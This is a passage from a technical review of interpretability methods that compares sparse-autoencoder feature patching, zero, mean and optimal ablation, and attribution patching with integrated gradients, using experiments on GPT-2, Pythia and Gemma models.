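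3. If it rises by less than $\tau$, leave that feature unpatched from then on. Otherwise patch it again.
4. Move on to the next feature.

A higher threshold discards more features, so varying it produces an ordering, with the features that survive the highest thresholds first. The researchers then patched the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on, and plotted the divergence against the number of patches. They made a separate ordering for each dictionary and for the principal components that served as a baseline. (Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible.)

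### Results at layer 11

The sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches than PCA to reach the same divergence. They also needed smaller edits, measured by the average length of the vector added to the stream. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty ($\alpha = 0$) had no such advantage, which suggests that the gain comes from sparsity and not simply from using directions learned by an autoencoder.

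Sparser dictionaries concentrated the relevant information in fewer features but could not get as close to the target output. The reason is visible in the formula. If all features are patched, the edited activation becomes

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\text{target}} + \varepsilon_{\text{base}}$$

which differs from the true target activation only in its error term. Any trace of "Mary" that the SAE failed to reconstruct is still there, and no choice of features can remove it. A larger $\alpha$ makes the reconstruction worse and so raises this floor. PCA has no floor, because all 1,024 components together can represent any activation exactly. Which method is better therefore depends on how close a match one wants: the sparse features get most of the way with few patches, but only PCA can get all the way.

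The number of patches is also meaningful only if the same directions have to work for many prompts. For a single pair of prompts, adding the full difference between the two activations at each token would bring the divergence to zero, using only one direction per token and no dictionary.

PCA is also a fairly weak baseline. An SAE has thousands of directions and uses different ones on different tokens, whereas PCA has no more directions than the stream has dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much choosing directions for each token improves reconstruction, leaving aside the first principal component. On Pythia-70M, a fixed set of 64 further components left 34% of the variance unexplained, the best 64 for each token left 21%, and an SAE left 12%. On Pythia-1.4B the figures were 66%, 53% and 23%. Choosing components for each token therefore closes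 part of the gap, but the SAE still reconstructs clearly better. Its advantage on IOI patches could be larger or smaller than its advantage in reconstruction.

Cunningham and colleagues say in their published abstract that their features localise the behaviour more finely than "previous decompositions". For IOI, the evidence is the comparison with PCA at layer 11. An appendix repeats the experiment at layers 3, 7, 15, 19 and 23, but gives the results only as curves. In an earlier version of the paper, they ran the test at layer 12 in the opposite direction, starting from an altered prompt and patching in features from the original to restore the model's normal answer. They found the same trade-off, in which sparser dictionaries needed far fewer features but left a larger minimum divergence.

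### Why the ordering gives no feature a share

Features generally don't change the divergence independently, so the drop in divergence at each step can't simply be read as the contribution of the feature added there. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 and "Alice" 0.001 on the base prompt, with the two reversed on the target prompt. Suppose also that patching the "Mary" feature only lowers the logit of "Mary" by 6.2, and patching the "Alice" feature only raises the logit of "Alice" by 6.2.

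| Features patched | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "Alice" | Logit of "Alice" minus logit of "Mary" | KL, patched output first | KL, target output first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.001 | −6.2 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| "Alice" only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| "Mary" only | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.68 | 2.42 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the patched output as the first argument of the KL divergence. On that measure, the "Mary" feature accounts for a drop of 2.42 when patched first and 1.67 when patched second. The "Alice" feature accounts for a drop of 1.43 when patched first and 0.68 when patched second. Each feature's contribution to the KL divergence therefore depends on the patching order, but its contribution to the logit difference is exactly 6.2 in either order.

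The direction of the divergence also affects which feature looks more important. If the patched output comes first, the score mainly penalises probability left on the old name, so the "Mary" feature looks more important, even though patching it alone leaves little probability on either name. If the target output comes first, as Conmy and colleagues had it, the score mainly penalises low probability on the new name, so the "Alice" feature looks more important.

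Redundant features cause a different problem. If two features both carry the new name and either is enough, ACDC discards the first one it tests, because removing it hardly raises the divergence. It then keeps the other, which has become indispensable. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first instead. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting the researcher must choose, and in one of their experiments it changed the result. A low rank may therefore mean only that a similar feature already had the same effect.

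It may also mean that the feature works against the task. ACDC discards anything whose removal raises the divergence by less than $\tau$, including features whose removal lowers it. Conmy and colleagues observed this with the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. ACDC missed them when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. Overall, ACDC still recovered the known IOI circuit better with KL divergence than with the logit difference.

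The choice of prompts further limits what the ordering can show. John is the repeated name in both the base and the target, so features that mark the repetition would probably fire about equally on both and go undetected. The experiment also applies the same set $F$ at every token, so the ordering doesn't show whether a feature acts at "Mary" or at the final "to".

Fifty prompts is a small number for ranking thousands of features. If only one prompt used the name "Alice", a feature specific to that name could remove that prompt's entire divergence of 3 and still lower the average by only 0.06. It would rank below a feature that lowered the divergence by 0.1 on every prompt. The ranking therefore depends on which names are in the sample and how often they appear. Selecting from so many candidates also favours features that suit these prompts, so the same features might do less well on new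 ones.

This does little to weaken the comparison between dictionaries and PCA, since both went through the same search. But it means the experiment supports claims about sets of features, such as "these ten features move the output most of the way", better than claims about any one feature in a set.

The earlier version of the paper tested single features in Pythia-410M on a different task. Cunningham and colleagues gave the model a name and had it predict the stereotypical gender. They ranked features by how well removing them hid gender from a linear classifier, then tested the top four on 32 training examples. In some early layers, removing one feature damaged the model's predictions more than LEACE did, and changed its output on ordinary text less. LEACE is a method for erasing all the information a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. The effects often carried over to a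 second task, predicting "he" or "she". But the researchers removed all of the activation along each feature's direction, including contributions from overlapping features and the error term. They therefore measured the effect of removing the whole direction, and setting only the feature's own activation to zero might have a smaller effect.

### The same name at different layers of GPT-2 small

A later experiment with Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small examined how the features that represent the name change from layer to layer. The base sentence was "John and Mary were at the restaurant. John gave a glass of water to", and the target sentence had "Max" in place of "Mary". At one token and one layer at a time, the experimenter set the base sentence's most active feature to its value in the target, then added the target's most active feature.

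At layer 1, one such swap at the "Mary" token was enough to change the model's prediction from "Mary", with a probability of 74%, to "Max", with a probability of 73%. Swaps at other tokens in that layer could not produce the new name.

The same swap no longer worked at layer 12, the last one tested. At the "Mary" token, it made "John" the top answer, with a probability of 39%. At the final "to", it lowered the probability of "Mary" to 20%, but "Mary" remained the top answer. This fits Wang and colleagues' circuit: by layer 12 the name movers have copied the name to the end of the sentence, so changing one copy leaves the other intact. There was also more to change at each place, because the number of active features on the sentence rose from about 13 at the earliest layer to about 112 at the last, and the swap still changed only the strongest ones.

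Turning up the added feature at layer 12 could force the answer "Max", with a probability of 99.9% at the "Mary" token and 64% at "to". But this required values outside the normal range of roughly 0 to 15, and the search went up to 1,000 and beyond. These results show how the model responds to a hard push along a direction, not how much it relies on that direction when it processes the sentence normally. Even within the normal range, the model's top answer changed quickly and unpredictably as the "Max" feature at layer 1 rose from 0 to about 10, so the effect of a small change there is a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

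The evidence is limited to one pair of sentences and to the most strongly active feature, which may not be the most important. The swaps also discarded the error term, so some of the drop from 74% to 20% at the final "to" may not come from the swapped features. Still, the change between layers is large enough to matter for the Pythia experiment. A short list of features at layer 11 describes how the model represents the name at that layer, and a different list could be needed a few layers later.

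## Ablating features one at a time in GPT-2 small

Cunningham and colleagues' prompts differed only in the name of the indirect object, so they couldn't use patching to find the features that mark "John" as repeated. Kissane and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-2 small by ablation, setting one feature at a time to zero and recording how far the logit difference fell. They used the results to answer an open question about the IOI circuit.

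### Three features at the repeated name

Wang and colleagues had traced the position signal, which steers the name movers away from the place where "John" first appeared, back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. But they didn't work out what the signal encodes. It could be the name's place in the text, the distance between its two mentions, or its order relative to some other word.

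The induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, so Kissane and colleagues concentrated on those layers. To check whether their SAEs preserve what the task needs, they first replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its reconstruction. The logit difference stayed roughly the same for layers 1 to 6, fell for layers 0, 7 and 8, and rose for the last layers. The KL divergence from the model's normal output was also fairly high for the last layers, so they think the SAEs were damaging the computation there. They suspect that these SAEs lack features for the negative name movers. As a result, they could not follow the circuit feature by feature all the way to the output.

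The ablation at layer 5 worked as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and write the layer 5 attention output at S2, the second "John", as a sum of features, a bias and the error term.
2. Set one feature to zero and leave everything else unchanged, including the error term.
3. Run the rest of the model and record the change in the logit difference.
4. Do the same for every other feature, and average each feature's effect over the prompts.

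Hundreds of features fired at S2 on at least one of the 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when set to zero. Removing the error term had a minor effect by comparison. Features 7515 and 27535 mattered most on BAB prompts ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ..."), while feature 44256 stood out on ABB prompts ("When Mary and John went to the store, John ...").

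To find out what the three features represent, Kissane and colleagues looked at the texts on which each fires most strongly. All three fire on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". The researchers read the two BAB features as "this token is a repeat, and it came before 'and' the first time", and the ABB feature as the same with "after" in place of "before". If this is right, the position signal is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

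The most important features in other layers were similar, although the researchers had not looked for this. Two features in layer 6 fire on repeats of words that earlier came before "and". One in layer 3 fires, for example, on "Flores" in a text that earlier contained "and Flores drove to". The paper labels this feature as firing when the earlier mention is followed by "and" or "or", but in its printed examples the conjunction comes before the mention. These features are not specific to IOI, since the layer 3 feature also fires on repeats of words such as "Mandarin" and "clots".

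The three layer 5 features come mainly from a single induction head. That head attends from S2 to the token after S1 in both kinds of prompt, so its attention pattern alone would not have revealed two different signals. In a BAB prompt, the token after S1 is "and", which may be how the head detects the order.

The researchers also used path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen part of the model. When they restricted the change to the information that the S-inhibition heads move from S2, the same three features stood out. This fits the route Wang and colleagues had proposed.

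A drop of 0.2 is about 6% of the model's usual logit difference of 3.56 and far below the 2.31 that Wang and colleagues' formula assigns to the whole position signal. Ablating a single feature could well have a smaller effect than removing the whole signal, because similar features in layers 3 and 6 remain when one in layer 5 is ablated, and two features both contribute on BAB prompts.

### A check that doesn't use the SAE

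The ablation shows that the model uses these features, but not that the researchers interpreted them correctly. In the standard IOI prompts, a name that comes after "and" is also the second name in the sentence. A feature for "second name" would therefore fire on the same prompts as a feature for "name after 'and'", and removing it would have the same effect.

Kissane and colleagues therefore tested their reading by changing the prompts. They ran the model on altered sentences, saved the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. They scored the result on a scale from 0, where these outputs are zero, to 1, where they are untouched:

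$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{zero}}}$$

In one version they replaced all the names with random ones and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name. They kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The patched model recovered 93% of the logit difference.

In the other version they changed only "and" to "alongside". The names, their order and the distances stayed the same, but the model recovered just 43%. Five other replacements for "and" gave between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus", perhaps the closest in meaning). If the signal were simply "second name in the sentence", these substitutions should have had little effect.

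The prompt changes are better evidence for this reading than the ablation is. The ablation and the inspection of example texts both depend on the same SAE, and the three features had the largest effects among hundreds of candidates. The prompt changes tested a prediction made in advance and could have refuted it. They also replaced the whole attention output at S2, so the result covers anything the SAE missed, and the inserted values came from real sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar distinction between exploratory experiments, which patch components one at a time to generate a hypothesis, and confirmatory ones, which patch many at once to test it.

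The check doesn't fully establish the researchers' claim that only order relative to "and" determines the position signal. With "and" gone, the model still recovered 43%. Part of that may come from other cues to position, and part from the repetition of the name, which every altered sentence preserved. An odd phrase such as "Mary including John" could also disturb these layers in ways unrelated to position. Because the test replaced the output of two layers at once, it doesn't measure how much each of the three features contributes.

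### Zero or mean replacement

Kissane and colleagues set feature activations to zero, but they could have used each feature's average activation instead. If a feature rarely fires on the prompts, its average is close to zero, so the two replacements have almost the same effect. They can differ a lot for a feature that fires often.

Suppose the ABB feature fires at strength 4 on ABB prompts and not at all on BAB prompts. With equal numbers of each prompt type, its average activation is 2.

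| Prompt | Normal value | After zero ablation | After mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| BAB | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Zero ablation removes the feature's signal on ABB prompts and has no effect on BAB prompts. Mean ablation halves the signal on ABB prompts and introduces it on BAB prompts, where it is wrong. Both can lower the average logit difference, but for different reasons.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needs, whereas spoofing inserts false information or information that conflicts with the rest of the activation. Only deletion measures what the component contributed, so they look for a replacement that causes as little spoofing as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the model's predictions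 closest to normal, and replaces the component with it. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, since a random replacement is a mixture of constants.

They compared six ways of replacing the values of attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on IOI. Resampling takes the component's value from another random IOI prompt. Counterfactual ablation takes it from the same sentence with each occurrence of a name replaced by a different random name, so that no name repeats.

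| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation about three times as much. Zero ablation's ranking of the components also differed most from counterfactual ablation's. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found zero ablation too aggressive. With zero ablation, a cut-down model needed more components to maintain good performance, perhaps because zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later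 layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

These results are for heads and MLPs. Zero ablation may do less harm with SAE features, because zero is a normal value for them. Optimal ablation could also make a component that detects repeated names appear unimportant, because a name repeats in every IOI prompt and the best constant may already signal "a name is repeated".

The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. *Successor Heads* found little difference between mean ablation and resampling. Its figure for succession, measured by the head's indirect effect, was 6.5% with mean ablation and 5.8% with resampling. But both methods use values the head produces, so their agreement doesn't show that zero ablation would have given the same result.

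In a later experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, zero and mean ablation identified different attention heads as driving the same feature. The experimenter trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 12. One feature fired on the second occurrence of a recent word, such as the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." To find which head drives this feature, the experimenter ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences with a repeated token and measured how the feature's activation changed.

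| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 is clearly the main source of the feature under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 slightly strengthens the feature, and the largest change comes from removing head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation. The experimenter attributed the disagreement to zero ablation, since heads never output exactly zero in normal use.

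However, mean ablation may also be misleading, because the experimenter averaged each head's output over the same sequences, all of which contain a repeat. It would therefore leave in place any "this is a repeat" signal that head 3 always adds. Averaging over sequences without a repeat, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI, would help show whether head 3 drives the feature. The current experiment shows that the result depends on what replaces the head's output, but it doesn't establish which result is right.

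A feature that ranks high under zero ablation may also be specific to one SAE training run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks the features of TopK SAEs by how much zeroing each one raises the model's loss on general text. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Among 50 random features, only 19 to 27 had no close match in the five most affected models, which include GPT-2. The GPT-2 result also held in a replication that ranked features by their effect on KL divergence.

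This happens because a few activations are enormous and lie almost entirely along one direction. Several features can together rebuild that direction as long as their components in other directions cancel, and each training run produces a different set of such features. Zeroing one of them breaks the cancellation and damages the model, even though the feature may represent nothing in particular. SAEs trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty largely avoid the problem, and in GPT-2 all of their top 50 features recurred. Kissane and colleagues used this type of SAE, on attention outputs rather than the residual stream, so their three features are less likely to be artefacts of this kind.

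### Token positions and the error term

Kissane and colleagues ablated features only at S2. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) removes a feature at every token except the first. The two methods can give the same feature considerably different scores. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the final "to" is also a repeat, so a feature that fires on any repeated token could be active both there and at S2. Removing it everywhere would combine its effect on detecting the repeated name with the effect of altering the position where the model makes its prediction. But an ablation only at the final token would miss any feature that acts only at S2.

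The same issue arises for whole circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that a circuit's measured faithfulness, meaning the share of task performance it keeps when everything else is ablated, depends on details of the ablation, such as whether the researcher treats a connection between two components as a single unit or as a separate connection at each token.

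Kissane and colleagues kept the error term in their single-feature ablations. Dropping it from the ablated run alone would distort the result. For example, if the model's logit difference is 3.5, splicing in the SAE's reconstruction might lower it to 3.0, and zeroing a feature might then lower it to 2.7. Zeroing the feature accounts for a drop of 0.3, but a comparison with the untouched model would give 0.8. At the late layers, where the reconstruction raised the logit difference, the mistake could reverse the sign of the effect. If the reconstruction raised it to 4.0 and zeroing a feature then lowered it to 3.7, the same comparison would show an increase of 0.2 instead of a drop of 0.3.

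Dropping the error term from both runs avoids this mistake, but it can give a different result from keeping the term in both. If the error term contains a weak copy of the feature's signal, the model can still use that copy after the feature is ablated, so dropping the error term makes the feature look more important. Keeping the error term measures the feature's contribution in the real model, while dropping it measures the contribution in a model that runs on the SAE's reconstruction.

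### Removing several features together

Ablating features one at a time can miss cases where one feature compensates for the loss of another. Kissane and colleagues' two BAB features have almost the same interpretation, so removing both might lower the logit difference by more than the sum of their separate effects, which only a joint ablation can test.

The Gemma-2-2B study also removed features in groups, ranking them by how much more strongly they fired on sequences with a repeated token than on matched controls. The model's accuracy at copying the right token started at about 58%. Removing the top 5 features lowered it by 2.6 percentage points, the top 10 by 4.7, the top 25 by 8.9 and the top 50 by 10.1. Removing random groups of 50 features lowered it by less than 1 point. The top 5 features accounted for only about a quarter of the effect of the top 50, so the ability depended on many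 features. With two retrained SAEs, removing the top 50 lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the training run.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used joint ablation with more careful controls in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They studied a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka SAE is a TopK variant trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary also reconstruct activations well.

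The model had to do four tasks that depend on information in the prompt:

- **Sequence copying:** find an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and repeat the word that followed it.
- **Word content:** give the label that the prompt associates with certain trigger words.
- **PrOntoQA:** apply made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- **Translation:** translate a word after seeing several examples.

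Each task had 50,000 examples from 1,000 groups of related prompts, and the researchers kept only examples that the model answered correctly. They selected every feature that was active at the final token both on at least 90% of all examples and, in at least 90% of the groups, on at least 90% of the group's examples. This gave 4 to 78 features per task.

They then set all the selected features to zero at the final token, kept the error term, and measured accuracy. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of other features, matched to the selected set in size and in how often and how strongly the features fire. The ranges in the table are standard deviations across these 20 sets.

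| SAE | Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sequence copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3 ± 0.4% |
| ReLU | Word content | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4 ± 4.0% |
| ReLU | PrOntoQA | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4 ± 1.4% |
| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7 ± 0.5% |
| TopK | Sequence copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7 ± 1.1% |
| TopK | Word content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6 ± 4.0% |
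| TopK | PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7 ± 1.8% |
| TopK | Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2 ± 0.6% |
| Matryoshka | Sequence copying | 4 | 64.3% | 95.8 ± 2.1% |
| Matryoshka | Word content | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7 ± 1.0% |
| Matryoshka | PrOntoQA | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1 ± 4.6% |
| Matryoshka | Translation | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5 ± 2.4% |

Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 12 cases. The controls matter because accuracy started at 100% by construction, so any disturbance could only lower it. For sequence copying with the ReLU SAE, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, but removing the random ones also lowered it by 1.7. Without a control, one would attribute the whole 4.3-point drop to the selected features.

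If the researchers measured firing rates on the same examples, the random features can't have matched the selected ones perfectly. Every feature that passed the 90% thresholds was already in the selected set, so the random features must have fired less consistently. This difference probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 18.4% versus 93.6%, but it could explain part of the smaller gaps. The controls also don't show that the damage is specific to the task, since some of the selected features may be necessary for processing any kind of text.

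The results also depend strongly on the SAE. On the same model and examples, removing five features lowered sequence-copying accuracy to 95.7% with the ReLU SAE and to 65.1% with the TopK SAE. This may be because the ReLU SAE spreads the relevant signal over more features or leaves more of it in the error term, which the ablation didn't remove. Hoang and colleagues point out that a large joint effect doesn't mean every feature in the set is necessary.

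Matched controls work for single features too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies features that represent one particular token. Across 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE, it tests whether zeroing such a feature lowers that token's logit more than zeroing other features of similar magnitude does. The features mattered more in some SAE families than in others. Kissane and colleagues compared their three features with hundreds of others at S2, but didn't match them by how strongly they fired. Removing a feature that fires strongly makes a larger edit, which alone may produce a larger effect.

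### The cost of testing every feature

Ablating every feature individually takes one forward pass per feature for each prompt. Kissane and colleagues' layer 5 SAE has 49,152 features, so testing each one on 100 prompts would take about 4.9 million passes.

Zero ablation only requires testing active features, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing where it is already zero. With about 20 features active per token, testing the active ones at S2 on 100 prompts takes about 2,000 passes, plus 100 for the untouched model. Mean ablation takes more passes because it changes any feature whose average isn't zero, even on prompts where the feature is off. The hundreds of features that fire at least once therefore all need testing on every prompt.

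Ablating features one at a time takes many more forward passes when it covers more than a single token and layer. Marks and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M together have more than 1,000 active features per token, so zeroing each one separately at every token of a 15-token prompt would take more than 15,000 passes. Testing combinations would take even more, since 300 features form 44,850 pairs. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all the features on a prompt's score from a single backward pass, which computes the gradient of the score with respect to the activations.

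## Estimating every feature's effect with gradients in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of every active feature in Pythia-70M at once. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". They studied four versions of it:

| Structure | Example prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
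| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In the two "across" versions, another noun stands between the subject and its verb, so the model can't simply agree with the nearest noun.

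### The indirect effect

Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in the metric when the feature takes its value from the partner prompt and everything else in the input stays the same:

$$\text{IE}_i = m\big(x_{\text{clean}};\ f_i \leftarrow f_i^{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The term comes from statistics, where it means the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of subject and the intermediate variable is the feature.

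The metric $m$ is the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, and the indirect effect is $m$ in the patched run minus $m$ in the unpatched run. Both subtractions reverse the usual order, so the sign changes cancel and a positive indirect effect means that the feature supports the right answer. The indirect effect equals the contribution $C_i$, with the replacement value taken from the partner prompt.

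Marks and colleagues treat each feature at each token position as a separate node. They also treat the error term at each place in the model and each token position as a node, which lets them measure how much of the behaviour depends on information that the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the indirect effect without running the intervention. If only one feature's activation changes, the metric is a function of that activation. A smooth function stays close to its tangent near the starting point, so the change in the metric is roughly the slope times the change in the activation:

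$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

A forward pass on the clean prompt gives the current activations, and one on the partner prompt gives the replacement values. A single backward pass on the clean prompt then gives the slopes for all nodes in the model.

The slope for a feature follows from the decomposition of the activation, $x = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$. Raising $f_i$ by a small amount moves $x$ by that amount along $d_i$, so the chain rule gives

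$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \nabla_x m \cdot d_i$$

The feature's gradient is the activation's gradient projected onto the feature's direction. Suppose a feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ fires on singular subjects, at 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". If the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation is $(-0.3, -0.1)$, the feature's gradient is $-0.18 - 0.08 = -0.26$. Its estimated effect is $-0.26 \times (0 - 4) = 1.04$, so patching it should shift the log-probabilities by 1.04 towards "are". If a feature's direction is perpendicular to the activation's gradient, its estimated effect is zero no matter how strongly it fires.

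The estimates for all features at one place in the model, plus the estimate for the error term, sum exactly to the estimate for replacing the whole activation, though the true effects don't necessarily sum this way.

If the program defines the error term as $x - \hat{x}$ and computes the gradients automatically, every feature gets a gradient of zero. Any change in a feature changes $\hat{x}$, but it also changes the error term by the opposite amount, so the activation stays the same. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error term as a constant when they compute feature gradients.

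Nanda introduced the technique in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project begun at Anthropic, and gave much of the credit to the team there. Related first-order approximations had appeared in 2016 and 2017. Nanda estimated that patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching. The approximation worked well for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses that researchers then check with real interventions.

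The method also requires a metric whose gradient is not zero at the unpatched model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that the KL divergence from the model's normal output does not meet this requirement. It is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. The difference in log-probability between two verbs has no such minimum.

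### Integrated gradients

A slope at one point can be misleading if the metric curves between the current value and the replacement. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points along the way. With $N$ steps, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\alpha f^{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) f^{\text{patch}}}\right)\big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}$$

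Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$. The formula in their paper leaves out the factor $1/N$, which is presumably a slip, because without it the estimates would be ten times too large. The factor changes which nodes pass a fixed threshold, but not how they rank.

Two features that back each other up show how the methods differ. Let the score be

$$\min(1,\ f_1 + f_2)$$

with both features at 1 and zero as the replacement value. The score starts at 1. Removing either feature leaves it at 1, because the other is enough. Removing both lowers it to 0. The slope at the start is zero for both features, since the sum is 2 and a small decrease leaves the score at its maximum. Attribution patching therefore gives each feature an effect of zero, which is correct for removing one but misses the joint effect.

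When both features move from 1 to 0 together, the score stays flat until each feature reaches 0.5 and then falls. At the ten values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, the slope for each feature is 1 at the lowest five and 0 at the highest four. The score has a corner at 0.5, so the slope there could count as either 0 or 1. Counting it as 0 gives an average slope of 0.5, so each feature receives half of the total fall of 1.

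In the opposite case, the score needs both features, as in $\max(0, f_1 + f_2 - 1)$. The table compares the two cases, with integrated gradients averaged over the whole path.

| Score | Fall when one feature goes | Fall when both go | Attribution patching, each feature | Integrated gradients over both together, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both features are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

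Integrated gradients gives the same answer in both cases because it divides the joint effect among the features that move, rather than measuring the effect of removing one feature. If only one feature moved along the path, the average slope would equal the effect of removing that feature, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. But that would require a separate calculation for every feature.

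Marks and colleagues save computation by processing nodes that don't depend on each other in parallel, including all the features at one place in the model. Nodes in successive layers need separate runs. Pythia computes each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so its 19 places form 13 successive stages. At ten steps per stage, the method takes about 130 gradient computations per pair of prompts, compared with one for attribution patching.

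Varying features together detects backup features only when they are at the same place in the model. If one feature in layer 3 and another in layer 5 carry the same signal, the method holds each at its normal value while varying the other, so both can receive an estimate near zero. This could happen with the repeated-name features that Kissane and colleagues found in several layers of GPT-2 small.

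### Where the first-order estimate fails

Marks and colleagues compared their estimates with exact indirect effects on 30 prompts with a relative clause between subject and verb. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their main experiments. They show the comparison in scatter plots but give no numerical measure of error, so it is hard to tell how far off an individual estimate might be.

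The estimates are probably less accurate in the early layers because a change there passes through more of the model before it reaches the output. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the network after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature made it less accurate.

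First-order estimates can be far too small when attention is saturated. If only one token's key changes, the attention weight on that token is an S-shaped function of its attention score, nearly flat at both ends. When the score is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the first-order estimate of the fall is only $12 \times 0.0025 = 0.03$. A feature that directs a head's attention could therefore appear irrelevant when the head puts nearly all its attention on one token.

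Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed a correction for this case in *AtP*. An attention head calculates its attention scores from vectors called queries and keys. When a query or key changes, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the improvement they found among attention components.

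They also found that attribution patching missed some important components because their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. For example, a component might directly raise the score by 5 and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 24%, the estimated total is $5 - 4.96 = 0.04$ instead of 1. To fix this, they introduced GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass with the gradient through a different layer set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. This disrupts the cancellation whenever the omitted layer carries part of the indirect effect.

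The improved method, AtP*, combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues still use it only to choose candidates, which they then patch directly in order of estimated effect. This removes components whose effects were overestimated. To check for underestimated ones, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an effect they could have missed.

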